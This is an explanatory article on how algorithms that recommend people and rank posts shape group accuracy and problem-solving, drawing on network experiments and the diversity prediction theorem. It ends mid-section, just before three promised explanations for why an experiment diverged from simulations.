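# How AI recommendations of people and posts affect group intelligence and problem-solving

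## What is social recommendation, and how is a group's performance measured?

In social recommendation, an algorithm chooses or suggests which people, or whose contributions, someone sees. The two main forms are peer recommendation, which suggests whom to follow, contact, work with or learn from, and feed ranking, which selects and orders other people's posts or judgments. Researchers in network science, psychology and computer science study how both affect collective intelligence, which is how well a group as a whole makes judgments, searches for solutions, generates ideas or coordinates.

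### A suggested contact and a ranked feed

Facebook has an example of each form. Its "People You May Know" feature suggests new friends, and Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system* (last updated in December 2024) describes how it works. The system first gathers candidate profiles, such as friends of the user's friends and members of the same groups. It then scores each profile by how likely the user is to engage with it, puts the highest scores at the top and filters out profiles that may break Facebook's rules. To calculate the score, the system predicts whether the user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept it. It bases these predictions partly on how many friends the two people share, relative to how many they have in total.

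Researchers often use a simple version of that signal, the Jaccard index, which is the number of contacts two people share divided by the total number of contacts that either of them has. If Ana and Ben have ten contacts each and four in common, they have sixteen contacts between them, and their index is 4/16, or 0.25. A recommender that relies on this index suggests connections between the pairs with the highest values, so it mostly introduces people who already belong to the same social circles.

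The Facebook feed recommends posts. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the system collects posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages, and a lightweight model narrows them to about 500. Other models predict whether the user will, for example, scroll past each post or open it in full screen. The system combines these predictions into a relevance score and shows the posts roughly in order by score, with some mixing to avoid a long run of videos.

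The predictions Meta lists for these two systems each concern one user or one pair of users. None concerns whether a group of friends collectively gets a fact right or solves a problem. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre, gives the commercial reason: most platforms rank by expected engagement (likes, replies, viewing time) as a proxy for user retention and revenue. The essay proposes collective accuracy as an alternative target for ranking. Judging whether that target makes sense requires a description of what the algorithm changes and a way to score the group.

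### What an algorithm can change in a network

A network consists of nodes and the ties (or edges) between them. In a social network, the nodes are people, and a tie lets one person see what another says or does. Ties can run in one direction only, as when someone follows a stranger who does not follow back. A person's neighbours are the people they have ties with. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, gives two standard measures. A node's degree is its number of ties, and the average path length is the typical number of steps from one node to another.

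A network's density is the share of all possible ties that exist. Its centralization is the degree to which attention or influence is concentrated among a few members. *The network science of collective intelligence*, a 2022 review by Damon Centola, treats centralization as how unevenly a network distributes its ties.

Density and centralization need separate names because two networks can have similar density but very different centralization. If five people form a ring, each tied to the person on either side, five of the ten possible ties exist, so the density is 0.5, and two people are on average 1.5 steps apart. If instead one person is tied to each of the other four and there are no other ties, the density is 0.4 and the average distance is 1.6 steps. Both values are close to the ring's, but centralization rises from its minimum to its maximum, because whatever the four outer people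 learn from one another must pass through the person in the middle.

An algorithm can intervene in such a network at several points. The most direct intervention is rewiring, which changes who has a tie to whom. "People You May Know" does this whenever someone accepts a suggestion. The effect depends on how the algorithm chooses whom to suggest. *Link recommendations* (2022) compared five such algorithms on synthetic networks and found that only some of them favour people who are already popular.

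An algorithm can also change what passes along ties without changing the ties themselves. When the Facebook feed cuts a large stock of posts to 500 and then sorts them, a friend whose posts always rank last is still a neighbour in the network but has almost no influence. A platform can also show a post to people who have no tie to its author. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks*, tested this separately from rewiring in a simulation whose users were language-model agents. In one condition, the algorithm added ties before the discussion began and then did nothing more. In another, it added no ties but showed each new post to several users outside the author's neighbourhood.

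Finally, an algorithm can make some contributions more prominent than others, even when everyone could read them all. Meta's *Facebook Feed Ranked Comments AI system* describes a small example, the ordering of comments under a post. Comments by the reader, the reader's friends and the post's author may go to the top, and the system ranks the rest by a score that depends partly on their popularity among all viewers.

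Prominence matters for centralization because attention can become concentrated even when the ties don't change. In the simulations of *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), ranking by popularity gave most of the exposure to a small number of posts and authors, and early engagement with a post brought it more exposure later. When the algorithm ranked all posts on the platform together, a few posts got most of the exposure, largely regardless of how well connected their authors were. When it ranked only posts from accounts the reader followed, more posts got some exposure, but visibility shifted towards authors who already had many ties. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what users with similar behaviour liked, kept giving exposure to nearly all active posts and every author.

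### Four group tasks and their scores

Whether any of these changes helps depends on the group's task. Most of the evidence on social recommendation comes from four tasks, and success means something different in each.

In joint estimation, every member guesses an unknown quantity and the researcher combines the guesses, usually by taking the mean. Centola recounts the classic case, in which Francis Galton collected about 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a county fair and found that their average was within 1% of the true weight. Researchers score the group by its collective error, which is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the true value. An average that is off by 20 therefore has four times the collective error of one that is off by 10. Individual error is the same squared distance for one member's estimate, and researchers usually report its average over all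 members.

Forecasts can be scored the same way by coding an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a group puts the chance of rain at 60%, its error is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if it rains and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it stays dry. This measure is called the Brier score. Whether a group seems to improve can depend on which average is used. Centola notes that when the first guesses are lopsided, with a few very high ones, discussion can bring the median closer to the truth without improving the mean.

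Searching for the best solution differs from estimation because members can see how good an answer is once someone has tried it, as when a team tunes a machine or a statistical model. Researchers usually picture the possible solutions as a landscape in which height stands for quality. A smooth landscape has one peak, and anyone who keeps taking small steps uphill will reach it. A rugged one has many peaks, so a group can settle on a lower one, and reaching the best solution may require changes that at first make a solution worse. Researchers measure the quality of the solutions the group finds, whether it reaches the highest peak, and sometimes how long it takes. Members must divide their effort between exploration, searching for new solutions, and exploitation, using and refining the best one known. The pattern of ties in a group shifts that balance, because people who see a neighbour's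 good solution tend to copy it.

Idea generation has no true value and no single peak. Hemmatian and colleagues do not include it in their five types of group task (competition, coordination, cooperation, contagion and collective decision-making), and its scores are the least settled of the four. Researchers can ask judges to rate ideas for originality or usefulness, measure how much the ideas differ, and calculate redundancy, the share of contributions that repeat one already made by someone else in the group. If ten people offer five ideas each and 20 of the 50 are repeats, redundancy is 40% and the group has 30 distinct ideas to choose from. An algorithm that showed everyone the same excellent example could raise both the average rating and redundancy, and reporting only the ratings would miss the rise in redundancy.

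In a cooperation dilemma, as Centola defines it, a person earns most by exploiting others, while the group earns most when everyone shares. Suppose four people have 10 coins each, and a common pot doubles whatever they put in and divides it equally. If all four give everything, each ends with 20 coins and the group has 80. If one person keeps their 10 coins and the others give everything, that person ends with 25, the others with 15 each, and the group with 70. Experimenters measure the share of members who contribute or the group's total earnings, and track whether either lasts over repeated rounds.

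Hemmatian and colleagues warn that claims with good support for one kind of task may be untested for others. The meaning of "diversity" also depends on the task. In estimation it means the spread of the estimates, and in idea generation it means the variety of proposals.

### The diversity prediction theorem

In joint estimation, collective error exactly equals average individual error minus diversity. Diversity here is the variance of the estimates, or their average squared distance from the group's mean. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

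Write θ for the truth, xᵢ for the estimate of member i, n for the number of members and c for their mean estimate. Then

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The proof needs only school algebra. Split each member's miss into two parts, xᵢ − θ = (xᵢ − c) + (c − θ), and square it:

(xᵢ − θ)² = (xᵢ − c)² + 2(xᵢ − c)(c − θ) + (c − θ)²

Averaging over the members removes the middle term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. This leaves average individual error = variance + collective error, which is the theorem rearranged.

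Since a variance is never negative, the group's squared error can never exceed the average squared error of its members. But the group can still do worse than most of its members. If nine people correctly guess 100 and a tenth guesses 200, the mean is 110, which is less accurate than nine of the ten guesses. In one experiment in *Wisdom of crowds* (2020), the group's estimate was worse than those of about 85% of the individuals.

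Under this formula, a group can become less accurate as its diversity increases. Individual error and diversity are calculated from the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. Suppose a group guesses 70, 90, 130 and 150 when the truth is 100. If the last guess changes to 190, diversity more than doubles, from 1,000 to 2,100, but the collective error rises from 100 to 400 because the average individual error rises by more than diversity does. In the three experiments of *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020), diversity had no significant correlation with collective error. The theorem is an accounting identity. It can show where a change in accuracy came from once the estimates are in, but diversity alone does not predict whether a crowd will be right.

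Research on polarization uses the same variance but treats it as undesirable. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues measure a network's polarization by this variance, and found that it was generally higher with recommendations than without them. Their agents' opinions had no true value to be compared with, so the results can't show whether the added variance made the group less accurate. When there is a correct answer, higher variance may go with either a better or a worse collective estimate.

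### When every member improves and the group does not

Social learning, which is acquiring a belief, idea or solution by observing other people, affects both terms on the right of the formula. People who see better-informed guesses usually move closer to the truth, which lowers individual error. They also tend to move closer to each other, which lowers diversity. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks* that influence makes the group more accurate if individual error falls by more than diversity, and less accurate if diversity falls by more.

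For example, suppose the truth is again 100 and the four members of the group first guess 70, 90, 130 and 150. They then see one another's guesses and revise their own in one of two ways.

| | Estimates | Mean | Average individual error | Diversity (variance) | Collective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 70, 90, 130, 150 | 110 | 1,100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| All move halfway to the mean | 90, 100, 120, 130 | 110 | 350 | 250 | 100 |
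| Uneven revision | 95, 95, 125, 145 | 115 | 675 | 450 | 225 |

When everyone moves halfway to the mean, all four members end up closer to the truth, and average individual error falls by more than two thirds. But the group's estimate is still 110, and its collective error is unchanged because average individual error and diversity have both fallen by 750.

The uneven revision is worse, although every member again improves, with misses shrinking from 30, 10, 30 and 50 to 5, 5, 25 and 45. The two people who guessed low have moved up by a total of 30, while the two who guessed high have come down by only 10. The low guesses had been cancelling much of the error in the high ones, and now they cancel much less of it. Individual error falls by 425 and diversity by 550, so the collective error rises by 125. A feed could produce this pattern without containing any false posts, by showing good evidence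 to the people who guessed low and very little of it to those who guessed high.

Individual improvement is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for group improvement. Suppose the correct answer is 100 and two people guess 100 and 120. If the first switches to 80, that person goes from exactly right to 20 off, but the pair's average goes from 110 to 100. A platform that tested a new recommender by whether each user became better informed would approve the uneven revision and reject this one.

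## How do a group's connections affect what it can solve?

A recommender changes a network in which people already influence one another, so its effect depends on how the group would perform without it. Researchers usually study the effect of a network's shape by giving the same problem to people, or simulated agents, connected in different ways. Centola concludes from such studies that a group's success at estimation depends mainly on how centralized its network is, while its success at searching for solutions depends mainly on how quickly they spread through the network.

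### Estimating together

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people see one another's guesses. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student gave five estimates for each of six questions about geography and crime, such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is. Between estimates, students saw no one else's answers on two of the questions, the group's average on another two, and everyone's earlier estimates on the last two. Students were paid only for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform.

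A few enormous guesses raised the average first guess for Switzerland's population density to 2,644 people per square kilometre, when the true figure was 184. The researchers analysed the logarithms of the guesses to reduce the effect of extreme values.

In an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, letting students see other people's estimates sharply reduced the diversity of their guesses but did not significantly change their collective error. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range of guesses, and the students became more confident. Their closer agreement and greater confidence therefore did not reflect a gain in collective accuracy. Lorenz and colleagues report that collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the average, although Hemmatian and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that social influence raises it. Lorenz and colleagues attribute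 the decline to a few huge guesses that had inflated the average. Seeing it led students, whose typical guess was too low, to raise their estimates.

The diversity prediction theorem implies that if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, average individual error must also have fallen. Centola describes a later reanalysis that confirmed the students' own estimates had improved. The students therefore became more accurate individually, with no detectable gain for the group.

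In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) used larger groups and varied the shape of the network. In each of 13 trials, they compared two networks of 40 people. In the decentralized network, everyone had four neighbours. In the centralized one, a randomly chosen person was tied to the other 39, who had no other ties. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, then twice saw their neighbours' average guess and revised their own. Another 320 people, in eight control groups, revised their guesses without seeing anyone else's.

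The researchers measured error as the absolute distance from the truth, in standard deviations of the first guesses. In the decentralized networks, the standard deviation of the guesses fell by 43% and average individual error fell from 0.99 to 0.76. The error of the group's mean guess also fell, from 0.70 to 0.62, declining in 12 of the 13 trials. In the control groups, the error of the mean barely changed, from 0.69 to 0.68.

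The explanation rests on a model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, in which people take a weighted average of their own guess and their neighbours':

new guess = α × own guess + (1 − α) × neighbours' average

The weight α measures how firmly someone sticks to their own view. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people, who can all see one another's guesses, guess 100, 120 and 140, for a mean of 120. If everyone moves halfway towards the average of the other two (α = 0.5), the mean stays at 120. But if the person who guessed 100 moves only a tenth of the way (α = 0.9) and the others still move halfway, the guesses become 103, 120 and 125, and the mean drops to 116. Social influence improves the group's estimate when the more accurate members adjust their guesses less than the others do.

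The more accurate participants revised their guesses less, even after the researchers allowed for how far each person's guess was from the neighbours' average. Decentralized groups improved more on questions where this tendency was stronger. It is less clear why accurate people revise less. Confidence might explain it, but Centola notes that confident people are not always accurate.

The centralized networks lost almost as much diversity, 42%, but their means did not reliably become more accurate. The means moved towards the guess of the person in the middle, the hub. When the hub's first guess pulled the group's mean towards the truth, the mean's error fell from 0.56 to 0.32, three times the average improvement in the decentralized networks. When it pulled the mean away from the truth, the error rose from 0.84 to 1.01. A hub can help even with an inaccurate guess. If the truth is 100 and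 the group's mean is 90, a hub who guesses 120 is further off than the mean but still pulls it towards the truth.

In these tasks, choosing a hub with a good track record would have done almost nothing to help a group get the larger gain. The correlation between a person's errors on different kinds of question averaged 0.04 for questions about counts and prices and 0.03 for questions about percentages. Someone who was good at counting sweets in a jar was hardly more likely than anyone else to be good at judging calories.

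Lorenz and colleagues' groups were also decentralized, since everyone received the same information about everyone else, so on this account they should have improved. In a 2018 dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, Becker argues from simulations based on the earlier experiment's data that the experiment was too small to detect the improvement. Centola likewise says that detecting the effect reliably requires networks of more than about 30 people. The gain in decentralized networks is therefore probably real but modest. It is also not universal. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) found in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* that the effect of centralization depends on how the first guesses are distributed.

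### Searching for a solution

Two bad estimates can average out to a good one if one is too high and the other too low. Becker points out that solutions to a problem do not work like this, because combining two poor designs does not reliably produce a good one. Someone in the group has to find a good solution, and the others have to adopt it.

Researchers call a network efficient if its average path length is short, so that news of a good solution soon reaches everyone. Efficiency favours exploiting known solutions over searching for new ones. This helps on a smooth landscape, because there is only one peak and copying the highest member brings others closer to it. On a rugged landscape, it can lead the whole group to a minor peak.

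David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated group problem-solving in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (2007). They used the NK model, in which a solution is a string of N zeros and ones, and K is the number of other digits that affect what each digit adds to the score. When K is 0, the landscape of possible scores is smooth. It becomes more rugged as K grows, because a change that improves one digit's contribution can reduce another's. Each agent could copy a better solution from a neighbour or look for its own improvement. Groups whose networks spread information efficiently tended to converge on inferior solutions, while groups in less efficient networks took longer but found better ones.

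For example, suppose six people stand in a line, and each can see only the people next to them. Ana, at one end, has a solution worth 6, close to a minor peak of 7. Finn, at the other end, has one worth 4, but small changes can raise it by 2 at a time to a peak of 10. The four people between them have solutions worth 2 that small changes can't improve. In each round, everyone copies their best neighbour if that neighbour's solution is better than their own, and otherwise tries a small change.

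Finn's only neighbour has a lower score, so Finn keeps climbing and reaches 10 in the third round. Finn's solution then spreads back along the line, and by the eighth round all six people have it. If all six could see one another from the start, Finn would copy Ana's 6 in the first round and abandon the better slope. By the second round everyone would be at 7, ahead of the line's average of about 6.3, but the group would never improve again because nobody would have a better solution to copy and no small change would help.

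Experiments with people have produced similar results. According to Hemmatian and colleagues, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd found in 2016 that partially connected groups were better than fully connected groups at finding innovations that combine separately developed lines of work. If everyone copies the first line of work that succeeds, the group has no other line to combine it with.

Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, tested the idea in 16 competitions where data scientists worked on hard statistical modelling problems. Some groups were fully connected, while in others members were connected only to near neighbours. The groups with the inefficient, neighbour-only networks consistently found better solutions. Centola adds that half of these groups found the best possible solution, while none of the fully connected groups did.

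However, efficient networks did better in a large experiment by Mason and Watts (2012). *Collaborative learning in networks* reports 256 web-based sessions in which groups of 16 people searched a two-dimensional landscape. Centola suggests two reasons why online games like this one have not matched the simulations. Casual players may not search the way professionals under competitive pressure do. The game may also have let players see which solutions were popular in the whole group, so that they followed the crowd instead of copying the best performer they could see, as the simulated agents did.

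In a 2016 study, Daniel Barkoczi and Mirta Galesic varied both the network and the way members learned from one another. According to *What Makes Groups Successful?*, a press release that year from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, efficient networks did better when members adopted the solution that most others proposed, and less efficient networks did better when members copied the best performer. Hemmatian and colleagues describe the general pattern as a pairing of opposites. Copying the best performer spreads a new solution at once, so the group needs a slow network to give the alternatives time to develop. Following the majority delays a new solution until several people have adopted it, so the group can use a fast network. The worst results came from pairing fast copying with a fast network or slow copying with a slow one.

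This would reconcile the experiments if Mason and Watts's players followed the crowd. Brackbill and Centola's data scientists adopted only solutions better than their own, which is close to copying the best performer. They did better in slow networks, as the theory predicts. But the experiments also used different problems, which may explain part of the disagreement.

People can also use their connections to collaborate. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), agents could either copy a better performer or pool different skills with a partner to find solutions that neither could have reached alone. Groups that only copied often did worse than the same number of agents working independently. Like the example above, the simulations compared a fully connected network with a line. The line did better when agents mostly copied, and the fully connected network did better when they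 mostly collaborated. When fast networks harm search, it therefore seems to be because they make copying easy.

### Letting people choose whom to follow

In all these studies, the researchers fixed who was connected to whom. Outside the laboratory, people follow and unfollow one another, often based on how well someone seems to be doing. *The Wisdom of the Network* (Almaatouq, Noriega Campero and colleagues, 2018), the preprint of a paper published in 2020, tested whether changing connections in this way makes a group more accurate.

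Participants in groups of 12 looked at scatter plots and estimated the correlation between two variables in each of 20 rounds. Everyone in a group estimated the same correlation, but some saw clear plots and others saw plots with few points or misleading outliers. The researchers told nobody how good their own or anyone else's plots were. The quality of each person's plots stayed the same for the first ten rounds. The researchers then reshuffled the quality levels, so someone who had seen clear plots might now see poor ones.

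The first experiment, with 719 people, varied whether participants could choose their connections. Some worked alone, some were in fixed random networks, and some could choose up to three people to follow and change their choices after every round. Those in networks first guessed independently, then watched their neighbours' guesses change in real time and could revise their own. After each round they learned how everyone had done.

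The second experiment, with 702 people, let everyone in a network choose whom to follow and varied the feedback they received. In some networks people saw no scores, in others they saw only their own, and in others they saw everyone's. Other participants worked alone without scores.

The table shows how much lower the error was in the better condition of each pair. The last two columns cover rounds 6 to 10 and 16 to 20, after the networks had time to adjust.

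| Comparison | Individual error, all rounds | Group error, all rounds | Individual error, after adjustment | Group error, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen ties against fixed ties | 17% lower | 18% lower | 36% lower | 40% lower |
| Own score against no scores | 7% lower | 11% lower | 21% lower | 29% lower |
| All scores against own score | 20% lower | 16% lower | 32% lower | 29% lower |

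All of these differences are statistically significant except the 7% and 11% differences between seeing one's own score and seeing none. Individual and group error fell together in every comparison, and the gains grew as people had time to learn whom to follow. Fixed networks showed no such improvement over the rounds.

Almaatouq and colleagues identify two mechanisms. First, when participants could see everyone's scores, they moved their ties to high performers, which made the network more centralized. After the reshuffle, the network became slightly less centralized while people looked for the newly well informed, and then it adapted again. Second, accurate people resist influence, as Becker and colleagues also found. This mechanism worked even without scores, because people who were confident in an answer could infer that a neighbour who disagreed was probably wrong and stop following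 them.

The groups did more than copy their best member. After adjustment, the plain average of a group with chosen ties had 21% less error than the best individual among those who worked alone with feedback, and its error varied much less from round to round. The best performers in the networks also benefited from seeing others' guesses.

These networks became centralized and more accurate, whereas centralization made results unpredictable in Becker and colleagues' experiment. Becker and colleagues chose the hubs at random, and a person's accuracy on one question barely predicted their accuracy on the next. In the scatter-plot experiments, someone with clear plots kept them for ten rounds, so past scores were a good guide to whom to follow. As Almaatouq and colleagues added noise to the scores in a simulation, the advantage of choosing ties shrank until the networks did no better than unconnected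 people.

A recommender is worth having only if groups do better with it than when people choose their own connections with good feedback on who has been accurate. Users already choose whom to follow, so an algorithm that outperforms a fixed random network may only be matching what they would have done without it. To recommend accurate people, an algorithm also needs a record of who has been accurate. The platform could instead publish that record and let users decide whom to follow, as the experimenters did.

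An algorithm may well be able to choose connections better than people do. The participants had only eleven other people to compare, and nobody could compare a million accounts. People also choose for their own benefit and may all follow the same top performer, which exposes the whole group to that person's mistakes. An algorithm could spread attention across several good performers. However, many platforms have no prompt and reliable measure of accuracy. Their algorithms are more fairly compared with connections people choose without seeing scores, which are also easier to improve on.

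### Predictions for an algorithm that changes ties

Adding ties evenly should have little effect on a group's estimates. In the simulations Becker describes, neither network density nor the average number of ties changed the effect of social influence. When a group searches for solutions, the effect of a new tie depends on how much it shortens the paths through the network. People who share contacts are already only two steps apart, so most suggestions based on the Jaccard index should shorten few paths, while suggestions that link distant circles should shorten many. Links between distant circles should help a group if the problem is easy, or if members collaborate or follow the majority. If the problem is hard and everyone copies the best performer, they should make the group settle on a solution too early.

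Removing ties should do the reverse. A group that copies its best performers should progress more slowly at first but end up with a better solution to a hard problem. Users may dislike the change because they would no longer see solutions that are better than their own at the time.

Redirecting ties towards a few people should help with estimation if the algorithm can predict who will be accurate next time. This requires that the same people stay accurate, as they did in the scatter-plot experiments, and that the algorithm detect when they no longer are. In Almaatouq and colleagues' simulations, networks that rewired quickly did better when conditions changed often, while slower ones eventually reached lower error when changes were rare. If accuracy does not last, redirecting ties connects many people to someone whose next guess may be as likely to mislead the group as to help it. Popularity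 is a poor substitute for a record of accuracy, since participants without scores tended to follow the better performers, but less consistently than those who could see everyone's results.

Centola expects social media networks to drift towards centralized, efficient structures, which spread familiar ideas quickly even when they are wrong. An algorithm that recommends popular accounts should speed up that drift. Centralization can help a group search for solutions, but *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence in exploration/exploitation problems* found this benefit in networks where ties run both ways, and not in the kind typical online, where ties run one way and attention flows to a central core. Sending more followers to that core should therefore not be expected to make a platform's users better at solving problems.

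The length of a trial should also affect which algorithm appears to work. Efficient networks tend to do better at first and inefficient ones later, at least on hard problems where people copy the best performer. In the example of Ana and Finn, a trial that ended after two rounds would have favoured the fully connected group.

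## Can an algorithm make a group's judgments more accurate by rewiring it?

An algorithm with data on who has been accurate in the past can direct attention to those people. It has no such data for one-off events or for people without a track record. Burton and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could still improve a group's forecasts using only the members' current estimates, or no information about the members at all. They devised three rules for rewiring a network while its members exchange estimates. An earlier paper, *Rewiring the Wisdom of the Crowd*, reported only simulations, and the 2024 paper added an experiment with 704 people.

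### Three rules for changing who sees whom

The rules apply to a network of 16 people who each estimate the probability of an event, from 0 to 1. They exchange and revise their estimates four times, and the algorithm can change who is connected to whom each time.

Under the mean-extreme rule, if the group's mean estimate is above 0.5, the algorithm shows the highest estimate to the three people with the lowest estimates. If the mean is below 0.5, it shows the lowest estimate to the three people with the highest estimates.

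Suppose the group's mean estimate is 0.6, the highest is 0.9 and the lowest three are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If those three people each move a quarter of the way towards 0.9 and nobody else changes, the mean rises to about 0.63. Because the rule pushes the group further in the direction it already leans, collective error falls from 0.16 to about 0.14 if the event happens, but rises from 0.36 to about 0.39 if it does not.

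The polarize rule preserves disagreement. The algorithm cuts the ties through which the people with the highest and lowest estimates see anyone else, so nobody else's estimate can influence theirs. It then shows the lowest estimate to the people ranked seventh and eighth from the bottom, and the highest to those ranked ninth and tenth. This pulls two of the middle estimates down and two up. If the extremes are equally far from the middle, these pulls roughly cancel and the mean hardly moves, but if the highest estimate is much further out than the lowest, the mean rises.

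The scheduling rule pairs people without using their estimates, and no two people meet twice. In a group of 16, well-chosen pairs give each person information from two people after the first exchange, four after the second, eight after the third and all 16 after the fourth. This requires people to pass on everything they know and absorb everything they hear. If partners only average their estimates, scheduling can shift the group's mean only when some people are more stubborn than others. The main advantage of scheduling over a fixed network may be that it stops well-connected members from having more influence than everyone else.

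A formula by Pilgrim and Becker (2024), in *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy*, helps to compare the rules. If people revise by taking weighted averages, then

change in the group's mean = s × c × r

Here s is the standard deviation of the first estimates, c measures how unevenly influence is distributed (the standard deviation of people's influence divided by its mean), and r is the correlation between people's influence and their first estimates. For example, if s = 0.2, c = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the mean rises by 0.03. Scheduling keeps c small. Polarize gives extra influence to two people at opposite ends of the range, so r stays near zero unless one of them is much further from the mean than the other. Mean-extreme gives extra influence to someone at one end only, which moves r away from zero and shifts the mean.

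Neither this formula nor any of the rules uses the true answer. Mean-extreme uses the estimates and the midpoint of the scale, polarize uses the order of the estimates, and scheduling uses a list of who has already met. An algorithm can therefore move a group's mean without any information about which direction is correct. *Crowd control* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) describes a different way to choose which estimates people see. The method uses people's known tendency to underestimate large quantities, which gives the algorithm some indication of where the truth lies.

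### Simulated forecasters

Burton and colleagues first tested the rules on simulated agents that had to judge whether a hypothesis was true. Each agent started with a probability of 0.5 and updated it by Bayes' theorem as it received evidence, and some agents received more evidence than others. The researchers varied the evidence's sensitivity (the chance of a positive signal when the hypothesis is true) and specificity (the chance of a negative signal when it is false). They set each to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, giving nine combinations.

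If both are 0.9, a single positive signal raises an agent's estimate from 0.5 to 0.9. If both are 0.2, it lowers the estimate to 0.2, because the agents take into account that the signals are usually wrong. These agents therefore moved towards the truth even when their signals were misleading.

The agents then revised their estimates with the DeGroot model of weighted averages. The weight on an agent's own estimate was

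α = 0.74 − 0.05 × error + random noise

An agent typically gave its own estimate about three quarters of the weight. Burton and colleagues took these figures from Becker and colleagues' earlier data, in which accurate people resisted influence slightly more. This link is weak, since an agent that was completely wrong gave its own estimate only 0.05 less weight, on average, than one that was exactly right, while the noise had a standard deviation of 0.06. The results kept the same pattern, with somewhat smaller effects, when the researchers removed or reversed the link.

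For each combination of sensitivity and specificity, the researchers ran 500 sets of four networks. The networks in a set started out identical, but one kept the same ties throughout while each of the others followed one of the rules. When sensitivity and specificity were both 0.9, the agents were nearly certain of the truth from the start and no rule made much difference. In the other eight cases, mean-extreme and scheduling reduced collective error because they lowered individual error by more than they lowered diversity (the variance of the estimates). Polarize increased diversity, but it increased individual error by more, so the groups became less accurate.

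These results depended on the agents having no shared bias. Their estimates leaned towards the truth before they communicated, so a rule that pushed the group further in that direction was bound to help, and one that exposed agents more to the wrong extreme was likely to harm.

The researchers then started the agents at 0.1 when the truth was 1. A signal that would have brought an unbiased agent to 0.9 now brought it only to 0.5. With this shared bias, mean-extreme often made the groups less accurate, and polarize improved them more often than before, though only slightly. An algorithm that uses only the estimates cannot distinguish a group that is mostly right from one with a common misconception, because both can produce the same estimates.

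The averaging model may also be wrong. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* argues that people move towards opinions that many others hold, rather than towards the average of the opinions they see. If so, a single extreme estimate shown among several ordinary ones would influence people less than it influenced these agents, and mean-extreme and polarize would lose much of their effect.

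### Forecasting real events

For the experiment, Burton and colleagues recruited 704 people online in January 2021 and placed them in 44 networks of 16, with 11 networks for each rule and 11 static ones. Every group forecast ten events due within weeks, such as whether Bitcoin would be worth less than $30,000 on 8 February and whether the United States would have rejoined the Paris climate agreement by then. Participants gave a probability and a short reason, then saw their neighbours' answers and revised their own, four times for each event. The researchers paid bonuses based on the whole group's accuracy and doubled them for the three best groups.

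Before collecting data, the researchers preregistered a comparison of the groups' collective error after the last exchange. It found no significant difference between the four kinds of network (p = 0.503). The table shows approximate errors from that analysis and how often each kind of group ended on the correct side of 0.5, separating the five events that most groups got right from the five that most got wrong.

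| Network | Collective error | Correct side, all events (of 110) | Events most groups got right (of 55) | Events most groups got wrong (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.27 | 56 | 46 | 10 |
| Mean-extreme | 0.28 | 55 | 49 | 6 |
| Polarize | 0.25 | 57 | 45 | 12 |
| Scheduling | 0.25 | 60 | 49 | 11 |

The groups were right on 228 of their 440 predictions, or 52%. Answering 50% to every question would have given an error of 0.25, so the groups' forecasts were of almost no use on average. Accuracy depended far more on the event than on the rule. All 44 groups correctly expected the S&P 500 share index to rise, but 42 were wrong about Joe Biden's approval rating.

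The last two columns fit the simulations with biased agents. Compared with static groups, mean-extreme groups did slightly better where most groups were right and worse where most were wrong. Polarize groups did the opposite. Each difference is a few predictions and could easily be due to chance.

Because the groups had started with different forecasts, Burton and colleagues also measured how much each group's error changed during the exchange, an analysis they had not preregistered. Here the kind of network did make a significant difference (p = 0.044), and polarize did best. Error rose by about 0.02 in the static groups and fell by about 0.01 in the polarize groups, so much of the apparent benefit of polarize was in avoiding an increase in error.

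This result became stronger when the researchers allowed for differences between the events (p = 0.005), and it held in a simpler statistical test, a one-way analysis of variance. It was not statistically significant when they measured error as the absolute distance from the outcome (p = 0.204) or the square root of that distance (p = 0.385). Squared error gives extra weight to large misses, so polarize may have reduced a few very bad forecasts without making the typical one better. The result justifies little more than running another experiment, because it depends on the measure of error and the researchers had not planned to look for it.

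The preregistered result does not rule out an effect of the rules. For polarize, the 95% confidence interval ran from an error 0.07 lower than in static groups (a reduction of about a quarter) to one 0.02 higher. The researchers had planned to recruit 1,280 people but ran out of money after pilot tests cost more than expected. The rules also significantly changed the variance of the forecasts (p = 0.001) without significantly changing individual error, so the rewiring did affect what people believed.

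Publicity for the study made stronger claims. In the University of Pittsburgh's *Meet Your Social Media Mediator* (2021), co-author Amin Rahimian says the study was the first to show that algorithmic mediation significantly affects group accuracy. The same article reports that the polarize groups were no more accurate overall than the control groups.

### Why the experiment did not match the simulations

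In the simulations without bias, mean-extreme and scheduling helped and polarize harmed. In the experiment, polarize looked best. Burton and colleagues suggest three explanations.

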